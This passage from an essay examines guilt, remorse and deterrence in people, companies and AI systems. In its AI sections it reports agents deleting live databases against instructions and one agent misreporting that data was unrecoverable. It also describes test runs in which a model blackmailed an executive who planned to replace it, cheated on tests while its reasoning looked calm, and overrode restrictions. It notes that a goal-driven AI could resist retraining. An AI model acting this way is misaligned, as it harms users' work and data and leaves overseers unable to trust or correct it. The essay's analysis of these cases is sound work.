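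Guilt also moves people to put things right. Björnsson and Hess (2017), in *Corporate Crocodile Tears?*, quote Paul Russell, who compares a person without moral emotions to one who cannot feel fear. A fearless climber may know that a ledge is loose and still step on it because the danger does not frighten him. Similarly, a doctor without guilt might know that she had harmed a patient and feel no particular urgency about it.

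Studies of people at work give this some support. Psychologists measure how prone people are to guilt by asking, for example, how bad they would feel about keeping extra change that a shop assistant gave them by mistake. In surveys and diary studies of American employees, Taya Cohen and colleagues found that guilt-prone people reported less misconduct at work. These are correlations, so the cause may be that guilt-prone people are more conscientious, rather than guilt itself. Guilt may also work mostly in advance, if people who expect to feel terrible about a mistake take more care and so have less to feel guilty about.

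Shame can also lead people to hide their mistakes. A doctor who cannot bear to look careless may leave an overdose out of the patient's notes, much as a doctor afraid of being fired might. The family then never gets a true account, and nobody warns the other wards.

Finally, guilt and remorse may show other people that they can trust the wrongdoer again. The economist Robert Frank argues that such emotions work as commitment devices. They put people at a disadvantage in the short run, but because they are hard to fake, they are evidence that a person will keep to her values even when it is against her interests. Shoemaker gives the example of someone who promises to help him move house and doesn't turn up. An apology or an offer of compensation may help, but in the research he cites, sincere remorse predicts forgiveness far better than anything else. If he learned that the person had only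 pretended to be sorry, he would probably withdraw his forgiveness.

An AI system might do one of these jobs and not the others. An AI agent that restores a file it deleted has repaired the damage, whether or not it felt bad. It is less clear whether blaming it would be fitting. Philosophers disagree about whether blame is fitting in two other cases where guilt seems to be missing.

### People with psychopathy

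People with psychopathy typically feel little guilt, remorse or concern for others. Many can still say which acts are illegal and why other people object to those acts, and courts generally convict them. If blame is fitting only for those who can feel guilt, then a psychopath who cannot feel any is not to blame for a murder he planned for months.

Many people find this hard to accept. If the doctor felt nothing when her patient collapsed, and had never felt guilty about anything, most of us would think worse of her.

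Shoemaker can explain why people think worse of the remorseless doctor without saying that she deserves anger. He thinks there are several kinds of responsibility, each with its own emotions. We feel disdain for a person's bad character, disapproval of her bad judgement and anger at her lack of regard for others. Psychopaths may deserve disdain for their cruelty, but Shoemaker doubts that they deserve anger, because when we are angry, we demand that they see the harm from the victim's side, and they may be unable to. On this view, people who think worse of the doctor are right about her character but may be wrong to resent her.

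Other philosophers emphasize moral understanding. Björnsson and Hess report Russell and Haji's argument that psychopaths lack the emotional reactions a person needs to develop it. A colour-blind driver can learn that the top light means stop without seeing red. Similarly, a psychopath might learn which acts other people call wrong without understanding what makes those acts wrong.

If Russell and Haji are right, guilt matters because it leads to understanding, and something that reached the same understanding another way might not need guilt. If Shoemaker is right, understanding would not be enough, because people who are angry at a wrongdoer want the wrongdoer to feel guilt. Psychopathy cannot settle which view is right about machines, because psychopaths seem to lack both the feeling and, at least on these accounts, much of the understanding. A better test would be something that can take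 moral reasons into account but feels nothing.

### Companies

Companies look like such a case. In April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed eleven workers and released nearly five million barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. Shoemaker, who lived in New Orleans then, remembers that everyone was angry with BP but nobody could find it. Protesters boycotted BP petrol stations, but the company had sold them years before, so the boycott hurt the small businesses that owned them. He calls this a paradox because a company seems able to do things that deserve blame, yet there seems to be nothing there for people to be angry with.

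Björnsson and Hess argue that a company can have everything about guilt that matters to responsibility:

1. A company can act on positions, goals and plans of its own, which may differ from those of the people who work for it.
2. What guilt contributes to responsibility is that it keeps attention on the wrong and moves the wrongdoer to repair it and change, without first calculating whether this will pay.
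3. Policies, training and habits can do the same for a company.
4. Therefore a company can have a "moral equivalent" of guilt, whether or not it feels anything.

They illustrate this with Acme, an imaginary maker of industrial chemicals. A competitor accuses it of polluting a river, and a quick internal investigation suggests that the accusation is true. The board votes to accept that Acme is responsible. Acme reprimands the managers who designed the production line, gives money to environmental causes and begins an expensive clean-up. Its staff gradually become more careful about pollution without anyone having planned it. Acme pays because its policy is to compensate those it harms, even when this costs more than it gains in reputation. All this could happen, Björnsson and Hess point out, even if every single employee privately thought that the accusation was false. (In their story, it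 *is* false. The competitor polluted the river, and Acme moves on to the corporate equivalent of indignation.)

One might object that guilt has to hurt, since people who are angry with a wrongdoer often want more than compensation and a change of policy. Björnsson and Hess deny that pain is strictly necessary, but they also suggest that companies have something like it. Pain disrupts what a person is doing, and she wants it to stop. Similarly, when a company is changing its values, they conflict with its old habits, and it tries to end the disruption. But the doctor's pain is bad for the doctor, while Acme's turmoil is bad only for its employees, many of whom did nothing wrong.

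Shoemaker objects that no arrangement of policies could amount to remorse, because remorse consists in seeing what one did through the victim's eyes. Björnsson put a difficult example to him, in which BP answers an angry letter personally, shows that it understands the outrage, brings in independent experts, holds regular meetings about what it should have done differently, and even seems to ruminate. Björnsson asked what more the letter-writer could want. Shoemaker replies that all of these are decisions and actions. In a person, they would be signs of remorse, and we could ask whether the remorse was real. But once we know all of a company's decisions and actions, nothing remains that could make its apology sincere or insincere.

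This last claim seems too strong. *Corporate Sincerity* proposes that a company is sincere when its statement is meant to express certain values and those values guide what it says. If BP apologised for neglecting safety while its managers kept cutting safety budgets to meet production targets, its apology would be insincere, and an investigator could discover this. So there can be a fact about whether a company means what it says. This answers Shoemaker's point about sincerity but not his point about empathy.

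Shoemaker concedes that sincerity may matter more than the feeling. He suggests that companies could commit to an automatic response, which he compares to a doomsday device. Whenever a company did wrong, the response would impose a serious short-term cost that the company could not treat as an ordinary business expense. This commitment would show that the company was sincere, as hard-to-fake remorse does for a person.

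One case suggests how much the feeling behind an apology can matter to victims. In *Corporations, Moral Agency, and Reactive Attitudes*, Mark LeBar (2019) describes James Murphy, an American prisoner of war who had to work in a Mitsubishi copper mine in 1944 and 1945. The prisoners had heat for only two hours a day, and many died of pneumonia. In 2009, Japan's ambassador to the United States offered a general apology to everyone who had suffered in the war, and many former prisoners, including Murphy, turned their backs and walked out. In 2015, seven Mitsubishi executives met Murphy privately in Los Angeles. They apologised for specific wrongs, such as the lack of food and medical treatment, and bowed to him. One spoke of feeling "a pained sense of ethical responsibility as a fellow human being". Murphy accepted the apology and said he had not expected so much feeling.

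LeBar doubts that anything in a company could take the place of what the executives did. They supplied their own feelings, since Mitsubishi had none. But the two apologies also differed in how specific they were. The ambassador apologised to everybody for everything, while the executives told one man, Murphy, exactly what their company had done to him, which may account for some of his satisfaction.

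The Mitsubishi case also shows why companies do not prove that moral understanding can exist without feeling. A company feels nothing itself, but it can borrow the understanding from people who have both. Even Acme, as Björnsson and Hess describe it, could maintain its conscience by hiring people with a good practical understanding of guilt.

An AI system has no staff, but it has learned from a great deal of writing by people who have felt guilty, which may or may not give it their understanding of guilt. LeBar, writing before machines began to apologise routinely, considers in a footnote whether an android like Data in *Star Trek* could apologise as the executives did. He admits that this is conceivable, and that our attitudes might change if such machines existed, but he thinks we don't yet understand what building one would involve.

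### Machines that confess

In July 2025, a Replit coding agent deleted the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin's live database after he had told it not to change anything. When he questioned it, the agent replied that it had panicked and called the deletion a catastrophic failure on its part. It also wrongly told him that he could not recover the data. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company began separating the agent's test databases from live ones.

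Other agents have since done much the same. Mallett's *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (2026) reports that an agent in the coding tool Cursor destroyed a company's database in nine seconds. Antipov's *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame", 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5, a model made by Anthropic, mistook a live system for a test one. Backups saved only some of the data. In a smaller case, a law professor asked Claude to renumber some pages and lost a syllabus and a year of lecture notes. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* quotes from the agent's message: "I deleted your files through my own carelessness".

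In Tangney's terms, these messages have the form of guilt, since they are about something the agent did. Google's Gemini produced something closer to shame. In August 2025, users shared conversations in which Gemini had failed at a programming task and then called itself a failure and a disgrace, in one case dozens of times in a row. A Google manager described this as a looping bug. That is plausible, because once a text contains several sentences of the same form, another one becomes the most probable continuation, and a model can get stuck repeating them. People who berate themselves also get stuck, but they do so because their failure bothers them.

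A confession is only useful if it is true, and "carelessness" explains less than it appears to. A careless person could have been more attentive. The agent may have misread an ambiguous instruction, wrongly predicted what a command would do, or had permission to delete files that it should never have been able to touch. The professor needs to know which it was to keep it from happening again. The Replit agent's "panic" has the same defect, since it is the explanation a person would give.

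### Why an apology from a model proves little

Language models learn from text in which people usually apologise for their mistakes. Developers then often reward answers that users like, and most users prefer an apology to indifference. A model trained this way will probably apologise for its mistakes whether or not it feels anything.

We can put this as a calculation. The odds that a system feels remorse, given that it has apologised, are

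prior odds × P(apology if it feels remorse) ÷ P(apology if it does not)

Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that the system feels remorse, and that it would apologise 95% of the time if it did and 90% if it didn't. After an apology, her estimate should rise to about 10.5%. Now suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that a colleague is sorry, and that people show convincing remorse 90% of the time when they feel it and 30% when they don't. If her colleague shows it, her estimate should rise to 75%. The numbers are invented, but they show why Frank's point about signals matters. Remorse is informative in people because it is hard to fake, whereas a language model can easily produce the words.

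Developers could also train a model never to apologise, and the lack of apologies would be equally weak evidence of what it felt.

Anthropic has run into this problem when asking its models about themselves. In its report on the model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic notes that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, began 54% of its answers to questions about its own situation with the words "This is a question I". Answers this formulaic are more likely to come from training than from introspection. Mythos Preview gave more varied answers. In 83% of longer interviews, it also raised the worry that its reports about itself were unreliable because they came from training, which is sensible, though training could have produced that worry too.

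### Looking inside the model

Researchers can partly get round the problem by examining what happens inside a model instead of what it writes. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They listed 171 words for emotions and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each one, in which a character felt that emotion. Then they fed the stories back into the model and recorded its activations, the numbers that it computes internally as it processes each token. For each emotion *e*, they calculated

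*v*ₑ = (average activations for stories about *e*) − (average activations for all the emotions)

and removed patterns that also appear in unemotional text. The result is an "emotion vector", a direction in the model's internal space that goes with that emotion. Researchers can measure how strongly the model's activations point in this direction at any moment. They can also "steer" the model by adding a multiple of *v*ₑ to its activations while it runs, to see what changes.

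One of the 171 vectors was for "guilty". It makes the model more likely to output words such as "guilt" and "conscience", but also "shame", so it doesn't separate the two emotions as neatly as Tangney does. One of the researchers' test prompts for it came from an imaginary user who had forgotten their mother's birthday and been at a party instead. The guilt was the user's, and the model needs some representation of guilt to understand such a person, just as a novelist needs to understand guilt to write about a murderer.

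Emotion vectors do more than recognise emotions in other people's messages. A shorter account of the same research, Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), describes a test in which the model worked as an email assistant at an imaginary company. It learned that an executive was about to replace it, and that he was having an affair. An early version of the model blackmailed executives in 22% of runs across a set of scenarios like this one. Steering with the "desperate" vector made blackmail more common, and steering with the "calm" vector made it rarer. Weakening the "nervous" vector also made it more common, as if the model had lost an inhibition. (The version that Anthropic released rarely blackmails anyone.)

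In another test, the model had to write programs that met impossible requirements. The "desperate" vector became more active with each failed attempt, and steering with it made the model more likely to cheat by exploiting a flaw in the tests. Sometimes the model's written reasoning stayed calm and methodical while it cheated. So a model's text does not always reflect even these internal states, whether or not there are any feelings behind them.

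Claude Mythos Preview has shown the closest thing to a guilty conscience. During training, developers asked it to delete some files, but a bug left it without a tool for deleting them, so it considered emptying them instead. As it did, a pattern of activations appeared that Anthropic's researchers had labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". The model emptied the files anyway. The researchers worried that rewarding it for this could teach it to ignore restrictions that it represents as moral.

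Further experiments on an early version tested whether such states restrain behaviour. Vectors for pleasant emotions became more active before destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission, and steering with them made these actions more likely. Steering with vectors for unpleasant emotions made them less likely, which is roughly what one would expect if feeling bad about an action helped to prevent it. But features that represent breaking a rule led the model to hold back in some contexts and made the forbidden action more likely in others. A model, like a person, can represent an action as wrong without being moved to avoid it.

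*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) argues that representing the concept of an emotion is not the same as having the emotion. A model trained on human writing would learn how guilt goes with confession and repair even if it had no emotional life. The steering experiments do not settle whether a model feels guilt, because strengthening any pattern that a model uses to predict text will change the text. Better evidence would be an internal state that tracks what has happened to the system itself and that human writing about emotion cannot fully explain.

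There is little evidence for such a state so far. Sofroniew and colleagues found that emotion vectors mostly reflect whatever emotion is relevant to the current passage, whether it belongs to the user, the model or a character in a story. They did not find a lasting emotional state in the model's activity, although a model can keep track of emotions by looking back at earlier parts of the conversation. In people, guilt can return without a reminder. The doctor may wake up at night a year later and think about the overdose.

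Researchers could test for something closer to guilt. They could compare runs in which an AI agent deletes an important file by mistake with runs in which it reads a record of a different agent doing so. If the "guilty" vector was much more active after the agent's own mistake, and if strengthening or weakening it changed how readily the agent admitted the mistake and repaired the damage, the agent would have part of what Björnsson and Hess describe in Acme. Its apology could also be sincere in the sense *Corporate Sincerity* proposes, because the concern it expressed would be guiding its actions. This might be easier to check in a model than in BP, whose motives investigators have to reconstruct from emails and minutes.

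Whether the agent felt anything would still be unknown. Anthropic does not treat its measurements of emotion vectors as evidence for or against experience. The question need not matter for Björnsson and Hess, but it matters a great deal for Shoemaker, at least when it comes to anger.

### Building guilt into a machine

Some engineers have tried to build guilt on purpose. In the late 2000s, the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who was designing software to make armed military robots obey the laws of war, gave his system a variable called guilt. It was a single number. After each attack, the software compared the harm to civilians and their property with the harm that it had predicted. If the real harm was worse, the number went up:

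guilt after the attack = guilt before the attack + an amount that depends on the unexpected harm

Arkin used simulations to test a design for a military robot in which a number represented guilt. Each class of weapons had a threshold, and when the number passed it, the robot could no longer use those weapons. At the maximum, it could not use lethal force at all. The number could not go down during a mission.

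The variable crudely reproduces one effect of guilt, since a robot that has done unexpected harm becomes more restrained. But it doesn't lead the robot to help the people it has injured, and it doesn't distinguish wrongdoing from bad luck. If a civilian runs out of a building that every sensor showed to be empty, the variable increases just as it would if the robot had ignored a warning. Human guilt isn't perfectly fair either, as Williams's lorry driver shows, but people can ask themselves whether they were at fault.

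Arkin's robot need not have felt anything, just as a fuse feels nothing when it cuts off the current after a surge. For many purposes, working without feelings is an advantage. The hospital could give its dosing system a similar counter, which would go up whenever staff confirmed a dosing error. Above a certain level, a pharmacist would have to approve every dose. This would protect patients equally well whether the counter was labelled "guilt" or "error count", provided that someone reported the errors.

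A developer might want to build a system that feels bad about what it has done. A system that cared about its victims might handle situations that no counter could be designed to cover, and if McKenna and Shoemaker are right, only such a system could be a fitting target of anger. But nobody knows how to build one or how to recognize it. A developer who succeeded would have made something that could suffer, and would be making it suffer. An unhappy system might not behave better, since steering with the "desperate" vector made the model in the blackmail and programming tests behave worse.

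In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith describe the character Anthropic wants Claude to have. The document, which Anthropic uses in training, asks Claude to own its mistakes, care about their consequences and learn from them, but without excessive anxiety or self-punishment. In Tangney's terms, this is the conduct that guilt produces without the attack on the self that comes with shame.

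The document also gives a reason to think that training could produce something like shame by accident. Askell and Carlsmith fear that even a narrow rule can change how a model sees itself. If developers trained Claude always to recommend professional help, even when this didn't help the user, it might learn "I am the kind of entity that cares more about covering myself" than about the user. Penalising a model whenever it admitted a mistake could do similar damage, since the model might learn to hide mistakes instead of making fewer. Anthropic's researchers similarly worry that training models not to express emotions might only teach them to conceal what is going on inside.

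For most practical purposes, then, the hospital should want a dosing system that reports its errors at once and takes more care afterwards, and it has no reason to want one that suffers over them. The patient's daughter may want whoever hurt her father to know what it was like for him. If so, neither a counter nor a well-written apology will satisfy her. She would have to talk to a person, perhaps someone at the hospital who chose to use the system and who is willing, like the executives who met Murphy, to feel sorry for what it did.

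## How fear of losing a job affects professional work

The patient's daughter may want the doctor to feel sorry, but the next patient mostly needs the doctor to check the dose. According to the motive argument, she will check because she has a job, a licence and a reputation to lose. This is a claim about deterrence, which means preventing bad conduct through the prospect of a sanction. Economists have a simple way to work out when deterrence should succeed.

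Suppose that the doctor cares only about herself. A precaution is then worth taking if

cost of the precaution < (reduction in the chance of an error) × (chance of being caught) × (personal loss if caught)

Suppose a hospital doctor can look up a dose before prescribing it, which takes $50 worth of her time and cuts the chance of a wrong dose from 1% to 0.2%. If she prescribes a wrong dose, there is a 25% chance that someone will trace it to her and the hospital will dismiss her, which would cost her $500,000 in future earnings. The check therefore saves her an expected 0.008 × 0.25 × $500,000 = $1,000, or $950 after subtracting the value of her time. Even if the chance of being caught and dismissed were only 2%, the check would save her an expected $80, which is still more than $50. So the fear of losing a job this valuable can give her reason to check the dose even without much supervision.

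American courts have used a similar calculation to define negligence. *Liability and Liability Insurance* (2014) describes Judge Learned Hand's rule that people are negligent if they fail to take precautions that would have averted an accident, and the burden of those precautions is less than the loss from the accident multiplied by its probability. Hand's calculation includes the patient's loss, whereas the selfish doctor considers only her own. If a wrong dose does $1 million of harm on average, the check prevents $8,000 of expected harm. If the check took $3,000 worth of her time, it would still be worth making for the patient's sake, but fear alone would no longer lead her to make it.

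### When dismissal is a threat

The figure of $500,000 assumes that the doctor could not walk into an equally good job the next day. Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984), in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, built an economic model around this point. Their workers dislike effort, and each chooses between working properly and shirking. Employers cannot watch them all the time, but they fire anyone they catch. Workers will shirk unless

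loss from being fired ≥ *e*/*q*

where *e* is what a year of proper work costs the worker in effort and *q* is the number of times a year, on average, that the employer would catch a shirker. If the effort is equivalent to $20,000 a year and the employer would catch a shirker about once a year, losing the job has to cost the worker at least $20,000. If the employer would catch a shirker only once in five years, it has to cost $100,000.

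When jobs are plentiful and all alike, a fired worker finds another at once and loses nothing, so everyone shirks. One firm could solve this by paying more than its competitors, but they would all do the same. At the higher wage, firms hire fewer people, and unemployment rises until being fired hurts. The wage *w* that keeps people working is then given by

*w* ≥ *B* + *e* + (*e*/*q*) × (*b*/*u* + *r*)

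where *B* is the unemployment benefit, *b* is the yearly rate at which workers leave their jobs for other reasons, *u* is the unemployment rate and *r* is the rate at which workers discount the future. Suppose that *B* is $10,000, *e* is $20,000, *q* is 1, *b* is 10% and *r* is 5%. With 10% unemployment, firms have to pay at least $51,000. With 5% unemployment, they have to pay $71,000, and as unemployment approaches zero, no wage is high enough.

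In the model, workers who are more likely to leave anyway lose less by being fired, which also explains why the doctor on her last day before retirement has so little to fear.

Besides facing unemployment, a fired worker may have to move house, accept a worse job or give up skills that only the old employer needed. Shapiro and Stiglitz leave out the stigma of being fired by assuming that all workers are identical, though they accept that people may work hard to protect a reputation for diligence. Someone whose reputation is already poor has less to lose by being fired. For doctors, reputation and licensing probably matter more than the unemployment rate, since a doctor without a licence can't practise anywhere.

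An employer might instead fine workers who shirk, for example by requiring a deposit from each worker and keeping it if the worker shirks. Shapiro and Stiglitz point out that a dishonest employer could then accuse good workers of shirking to keep their deposits. Many workers also couldn't afford a large enough deposit. Borrowing the money wouldn't help much, because a worker who can go bankrupt has little of her own at stake.

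The dosing example shows why people with few assets are hard to deter with fines. Suppose the doctor has $20,000 in savings and no job to lose, and the fine for a wrong dose is $500,000. She can lose at most $20,000, so the check saves her an expected 0.008 × 0.25 × $20,000 = $40, which is less than the $50 it costs. Raising the fine to $5 million would not change this, but raising the chance of catching her from 25% to 50% would make the check worthwhile, since it would then save her $80.

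### Having to answer to someone

People also care about having to explain themselves, even when nobody can punish them. *Reimagining accountability in K–12 education* (Gill, Lerner and Meosky, 2016) cites earlier research that identified four things that make people feel accountable: knowing that someone is watching, that others can trace an action to them, that they will have to give reasons, or that consequences will depend on how well they do. Only the last involves sanctions or rewards.

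Psychologists often study accountability by telling some participants that they will have to justify their judgements to somebody, then comparing them with participants who expect no questions. Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed this research in *Accounting for the effects of accountability* and concluded that only rather special forms of accountability make people think harder and more self-critically. People are more likely to think this way if they learn before making up their minds that they will have to justify themselves, if they do not know what the other person thinks, and if they accept that person's right to ask. When they do know what the other person thinks, agreeing is easiest. Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that political leaders routinely spend a lot of time with pollsters, who measure public opinion.

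Accountability can also make judgement worse. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) lists experiments in which accountable people estimated probabilities more accurately and paid more attention to evidence against their views. In other experiments, accountable people became more defensive, put more resources into failing projects and let irrelevant details distract them. A doctor who has to justify a diagnosis might think about it more carefully before announcing it, but afterwards she may defend it for too long.

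What people have to answer for also matters. A hospital could ask whether the doctor looked up the dose, which is process accountability, or whether the patient fell ill, which is outcome accountability. A doctor who makes every check will still prescribe the wrong dose 0.2% of the time, so a hospital that looks only at outcomes will sometimes dismiss a careful doctor and keep a careless one who was lucky. People can also manipulate the measure of success. Tetlock and Mellers describe managers at the food company Heinz who received bonuses only if earnings rose each year. The managers kept earnings rising steadily by changing the timing of shipments and paying in advance for services, at a cost to the company as a whole. Process accountability can fail too, if doctors get used to ticking a box marked "dose checked" without checking.

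American schools provide some evidence about the effects of threatening people's jobs. Under the No Child Left Behind Act of 2002, states could close schools that persistently missed their test targets or replace their staff. Gill and colleagues report that most field studies of high-stakes testing found benefits in at least some schools, grades and subjects. Many schools also neglected untested subjects, and some educators cheated. The threat apparently made people work harder to raise scores, which only partly meant teaching better.

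TEP Charter School in New York, which Gill and colleagues describe, paid its teachers $125,000 a year, offered no tenure and renewed contracts according to performance. Shapiro and Stiglitz would expect teachers to want to keep such a job. But the school also screened applicants by having them teach for a day, and its teachers observed one another at least twice a week and gave written feedback. After four years, its first pupils were more than a year and a half ahead of a comparison group in mathematics. Fear of dismissal may have contributed, but so may better recruits and advice from colleagues.

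### Fear of being sued

There is far more evidence about lawsuits against doctors, because American states have repeatedly changed how much injured patients can win in court. Mello, Frakes and colleagues (2020), in *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality*, reviewed 37 studies that compared the quality of care where doctors faced higher and lower risks of liability:

| What researchers measured | Studies | Found no evidence that liability improved care | Found some evidence |
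|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths, outside obstetrics | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Obstetric care | 16 | 9 | 7 |
| Readmissions and avoidable admissions | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Other measures, such as complications | 12 | 7 | 5 |

(Some studies measured more than one thing.) Much of the positive evidence was weak. For example, one of the seven obstetric studies tested 56 statistical models and found significant results in two, no more than chance might produce.

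Active-duty service members cannot sue American military doctors for malpractice, although other patients can, which provides an unusually clear test of how fear of lawsuits affects care. In work that Mello and colleagues review, Frakes and Gruber found no sign that this immunity led to more birth complications, newborn deaths or readmissions. *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026) reports that Frakes and Gruber also found that immunity reduced spending on hospital care and the use of diagnostic procedures. These results suggest that doctors who feared lawsuits were ordering some tests that did their patients little good.

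The main contrary evidence comes from *The deterrent effect of tort law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022), which found more preventable injuries in hospitals after states limited the compensation that patients can receive for harms such as pain and suffering. Mello and colleagues reviewed an earlier version, in which the share of patients who suffered at least one such injury rose by 0.16 percentage points, or about one extra patient in 625. They found no obvious flaw, but only five states had changed their laws, so something else that happened in those states could explain the result.

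Courtemanche and Garuccio reviewed more than 100 pieces of evidence, including Zabinski and Black's, and concluded that these limits do not generally make patients worse off. They warn that a study may find no effect because its estimates are too imprecise to detect one. Their review was funded by an association of hospitals, which have an interest in limiting lawsuits.

The deterrence formula helps explain why the threat of a lawsuit does so little to deter negligence. The doctor's personal loss is small, because her insurer pays the damages and usually does not raise her premium afterwards. The chance that a negligent doctor will face a claim is also small, since most injuries from negligence never lead to one. Meanwhile, many patients sue doctors who did nothing wrong, so taking care gives less protection than it should. Some errors are also momentary lapses. A doctor who misreads "1"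 as "10" is not trying to save money, so a larger penalty may not prevent the mistake.

Doctors are nevertheless afraid of lawsuits. *Burnout, PTSD, and Medical Error* describes a survey of 282 doctors who had recently faced malpractice claims. More than half had significant psychological reactions, 36% ordered more tests afterwards, and about a fifth avoided certain patients or procedures. Fear changed what these doctors did, but an extra test may protect the doctor without helping the patient, and refusing a risky operation may harm a patient who needs it.

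Dismissal might be a better deterrent than a lawsuit, because malpractice insurance does not replace a lost career. The studies of liability cannot show whether this is true. Except for the military research, they also compare higher liability with lower liability rather than with no liability, so a small risk of a lawsuit might affect professionals' work even if increasing that risk does not.

### Hiding a mistake

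Once an error has happened, the same fear gives a professional a reason to hide it. Suppose the doctor realises that she prescribed 10 milligrams and that she can no longer prevent the harm. If she does nothing, there is a 25% chance that someone will trace the overdose to her, but altering the notes would cut that to 5%. Altering them is therefore worth (0.25 − 0.05) × $500,000 = $100,000 to her, a hundred times what the original check was worth.

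Fear of dismissal gives her a reason to check the dose, but after an error it also gives her a reason to falsify the record. Admitting the error is her worst option, since she would lose the full $500,000 for certain. Increasing her loss from dismissal would not help, because doubling it would double the value of hiding the error as well as the value of checking the dose.

The hospital could improve matters by being more lenient with people who report their errors. Suppose an error she reports costs her only $10,000, mostly in time spent on an investigation and retraining, while hidden errors still lead to dismissal if discovered. Hiding the overdose has an expected cost of 0.05 × $500,000 = $25,000, so she does better by reporting it. She still has a reason to check doses, because the check saves her an expected 0.008 × $10,000 = $80. But if reporting an error cost her less than $6,250,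 the check would no longer be worth $50 to her.

The organisational researcher Amy Edmondson came across the effects of fear almost by accident. In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), she compared medication errors in eight hospital units with staff members' opinions of their managers and colleagues. She expected well-led teams to make fewer errors, but investigators detected more errors in those units. Edmondson suspected that staff there were more willing to talk about mistakes. Another researcher, who did not know the error rates, then visited the units and interviewed staff. In some units, nurses described mistakes as normal and worth discussing, while in others they expected blame. The more open units generally had more detected errors.

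Eight units are too few to prove much, and nobody knows how many errors each unit really made. But the study shows why error records can mislead a manager who uses them to decide whom to punish. If two wards each have 20 errors, but staff report 15 in one and 3 in the other, the manager may punish the more honest ward, giving its staff good reason to report less next year.

Lawsuits seem to have a similar effect. Sage and Underhill (2020) write in *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care* that blame and shame lead many doctors to see malpractice claims almost as criminal accusations, which makes the doctors less open. As an alternative, Mello and colleagues recommend programmes in which a hospital tells patients promptly when something has gone wrong, investigates, and offers compensation if the care was substandard. Negligence is more likely to have consequences under these programmes,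 but the hospital bears most of the cost rather than the individual doctor.

### Other reasons to take care

The formula leaves out everything the doctor cares about besides herself. The obvious addition is her conscience. If harming a patient would trouble her as much as losing $10,000, the check is worth $80 to her even if nobody could trace the error. Altering the notes would not relieve her guilt and might add to it.

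Sage and Underhill list other motives. Doctors enjoy mastering their field, value their independence, and want to help their teams as well as their patients. They value a good reputation partly for its own sake and partly because patients use it to choose a doctor. Sage and Underhill warn that legal threats may weaken some of these motives, as financial incentives sometimes do. Someone who checked doses out of pride might come to see checking as a way to avoid lawsuits, and stop when the threat disappeared.

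Professional standards can also improve care without frightening anyone. In *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, Frakes and Jena (2016) found some evidence that treatment improved when states began to expect doctors to meet higher clinical standards, but no evidence that it got worse when states limited the compensation patients could win. A doctor who learns that she ought to look up every dose may simply start doing so. Licensing exams work partly this way, by requiring doctors to learn the right dose and keeping out those who don't.

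Dismissing a dangerous doctor can stop her from harming more of a hospital's patients, even if fear of dismissal never changed how any doctor there worked. Some of the benefit that people attribute to fear may therefore come from removing dangerous professionals.

The second premise of the motive argument, that the motive to be careful comes from the prospect of sanctions, is therefore too strong. Military doctors whose patients could not sue them did not provide noticeably worse care. They may still have feared for their careers, so this does not show that doctors would be careful without any sanctions. But sanctions are only one of several reasons to be careful, and the threat of a lawsuit, at least, seems to be a weak one.

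Taking responsibility also cannot consist in fear. A doctor who looks up every dose only because she is afraid of losing her job is careful, and her patients benefit. But if she gives a wrong dose anyway and alters the notes out of the same fear, she is avoiding responsibility. If she later reports the error, knowing that it may end her career, she takes responsibility despite her fear. She accepted the risk of sanctions when she signed the prescription, and that risk helps make her signature a serious commitment even if she never thinks about punishment.

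## Whether an AI system can be given something to lose

The doctor's signature puts her licence and her career at risk. According to the motive argument, an AI system can't take such a risk, because no sanction can take anything from it. After an overdose, the hospital can stop using its dosing system, and the developers can withdraw the system everywhere or change how it works. But a sanction deters only if the prospect of it affects what someone does, and it is not obvious who that would be in the case of an AI system.

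### What would count as dismissal

Ending the conversation in which the system recommended 10 milligrams would be a poor substitute for dismissal, because the conversation would have ended within minutes even if the dose had been right. Similarly, if a hospital dismissed all its doctors at the end of every shift, the threat of dismissal would give them no reason to be careful.

Withdrawing the model is more like suspending a doctor's licence. In 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) reports that Anthropic briefly suspended both models for everybody because it could not check users' nationalities in real time, and restored them after the government lifted the restriction. A suspended doctor would lose income and have to explain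 the gap to her next employer. Anthropic lost business and its customers lost a tool, but it is hard to name anything that the models lost.

Some users lose a great deal when a developer retires an AI model. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes an online community whose members have romantic relationships with AI companions. Losing the model behind a companion can feel to them like the death of a loved one.

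Retraining has no close human equivalent. A doctor who prescribes an overdose and then takes a course on prescribing remembers both, whereas a retrained model has slightly different weights and usually no record of the patient. Retraining could still be a loss to a system with goals, because the retrained system might no longer pursue them. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out in *How to Count AIs* that such a system would have a reason to resist retraining.

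DeBardeleben, a researcher at Los Alamos National Laboratory, regards changing a model after an incident as "engineering feedback rather than institutional accountability". A scientist considering hiding a problem in a simulation knows that it may damage her career, and this may stop her. If an AI agent hides the same problem, people may investigate and change the system afterwards, but the agent has no career to protect when it acts.

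### Whose loss it would be

Arbel and colleagues use a story about identical twins to show why a sanction has to fall on the right target. Whenever either twin does wrong, Anna gets the blame. Betty can misbehave freely if she doesn't care about Anna. Suppose instead that each twin is happy as long as either gets what she wants. Punishing one still achieves nothing, because the other can enjoy the proceeds. To deter these twins, a court would have to punish both.

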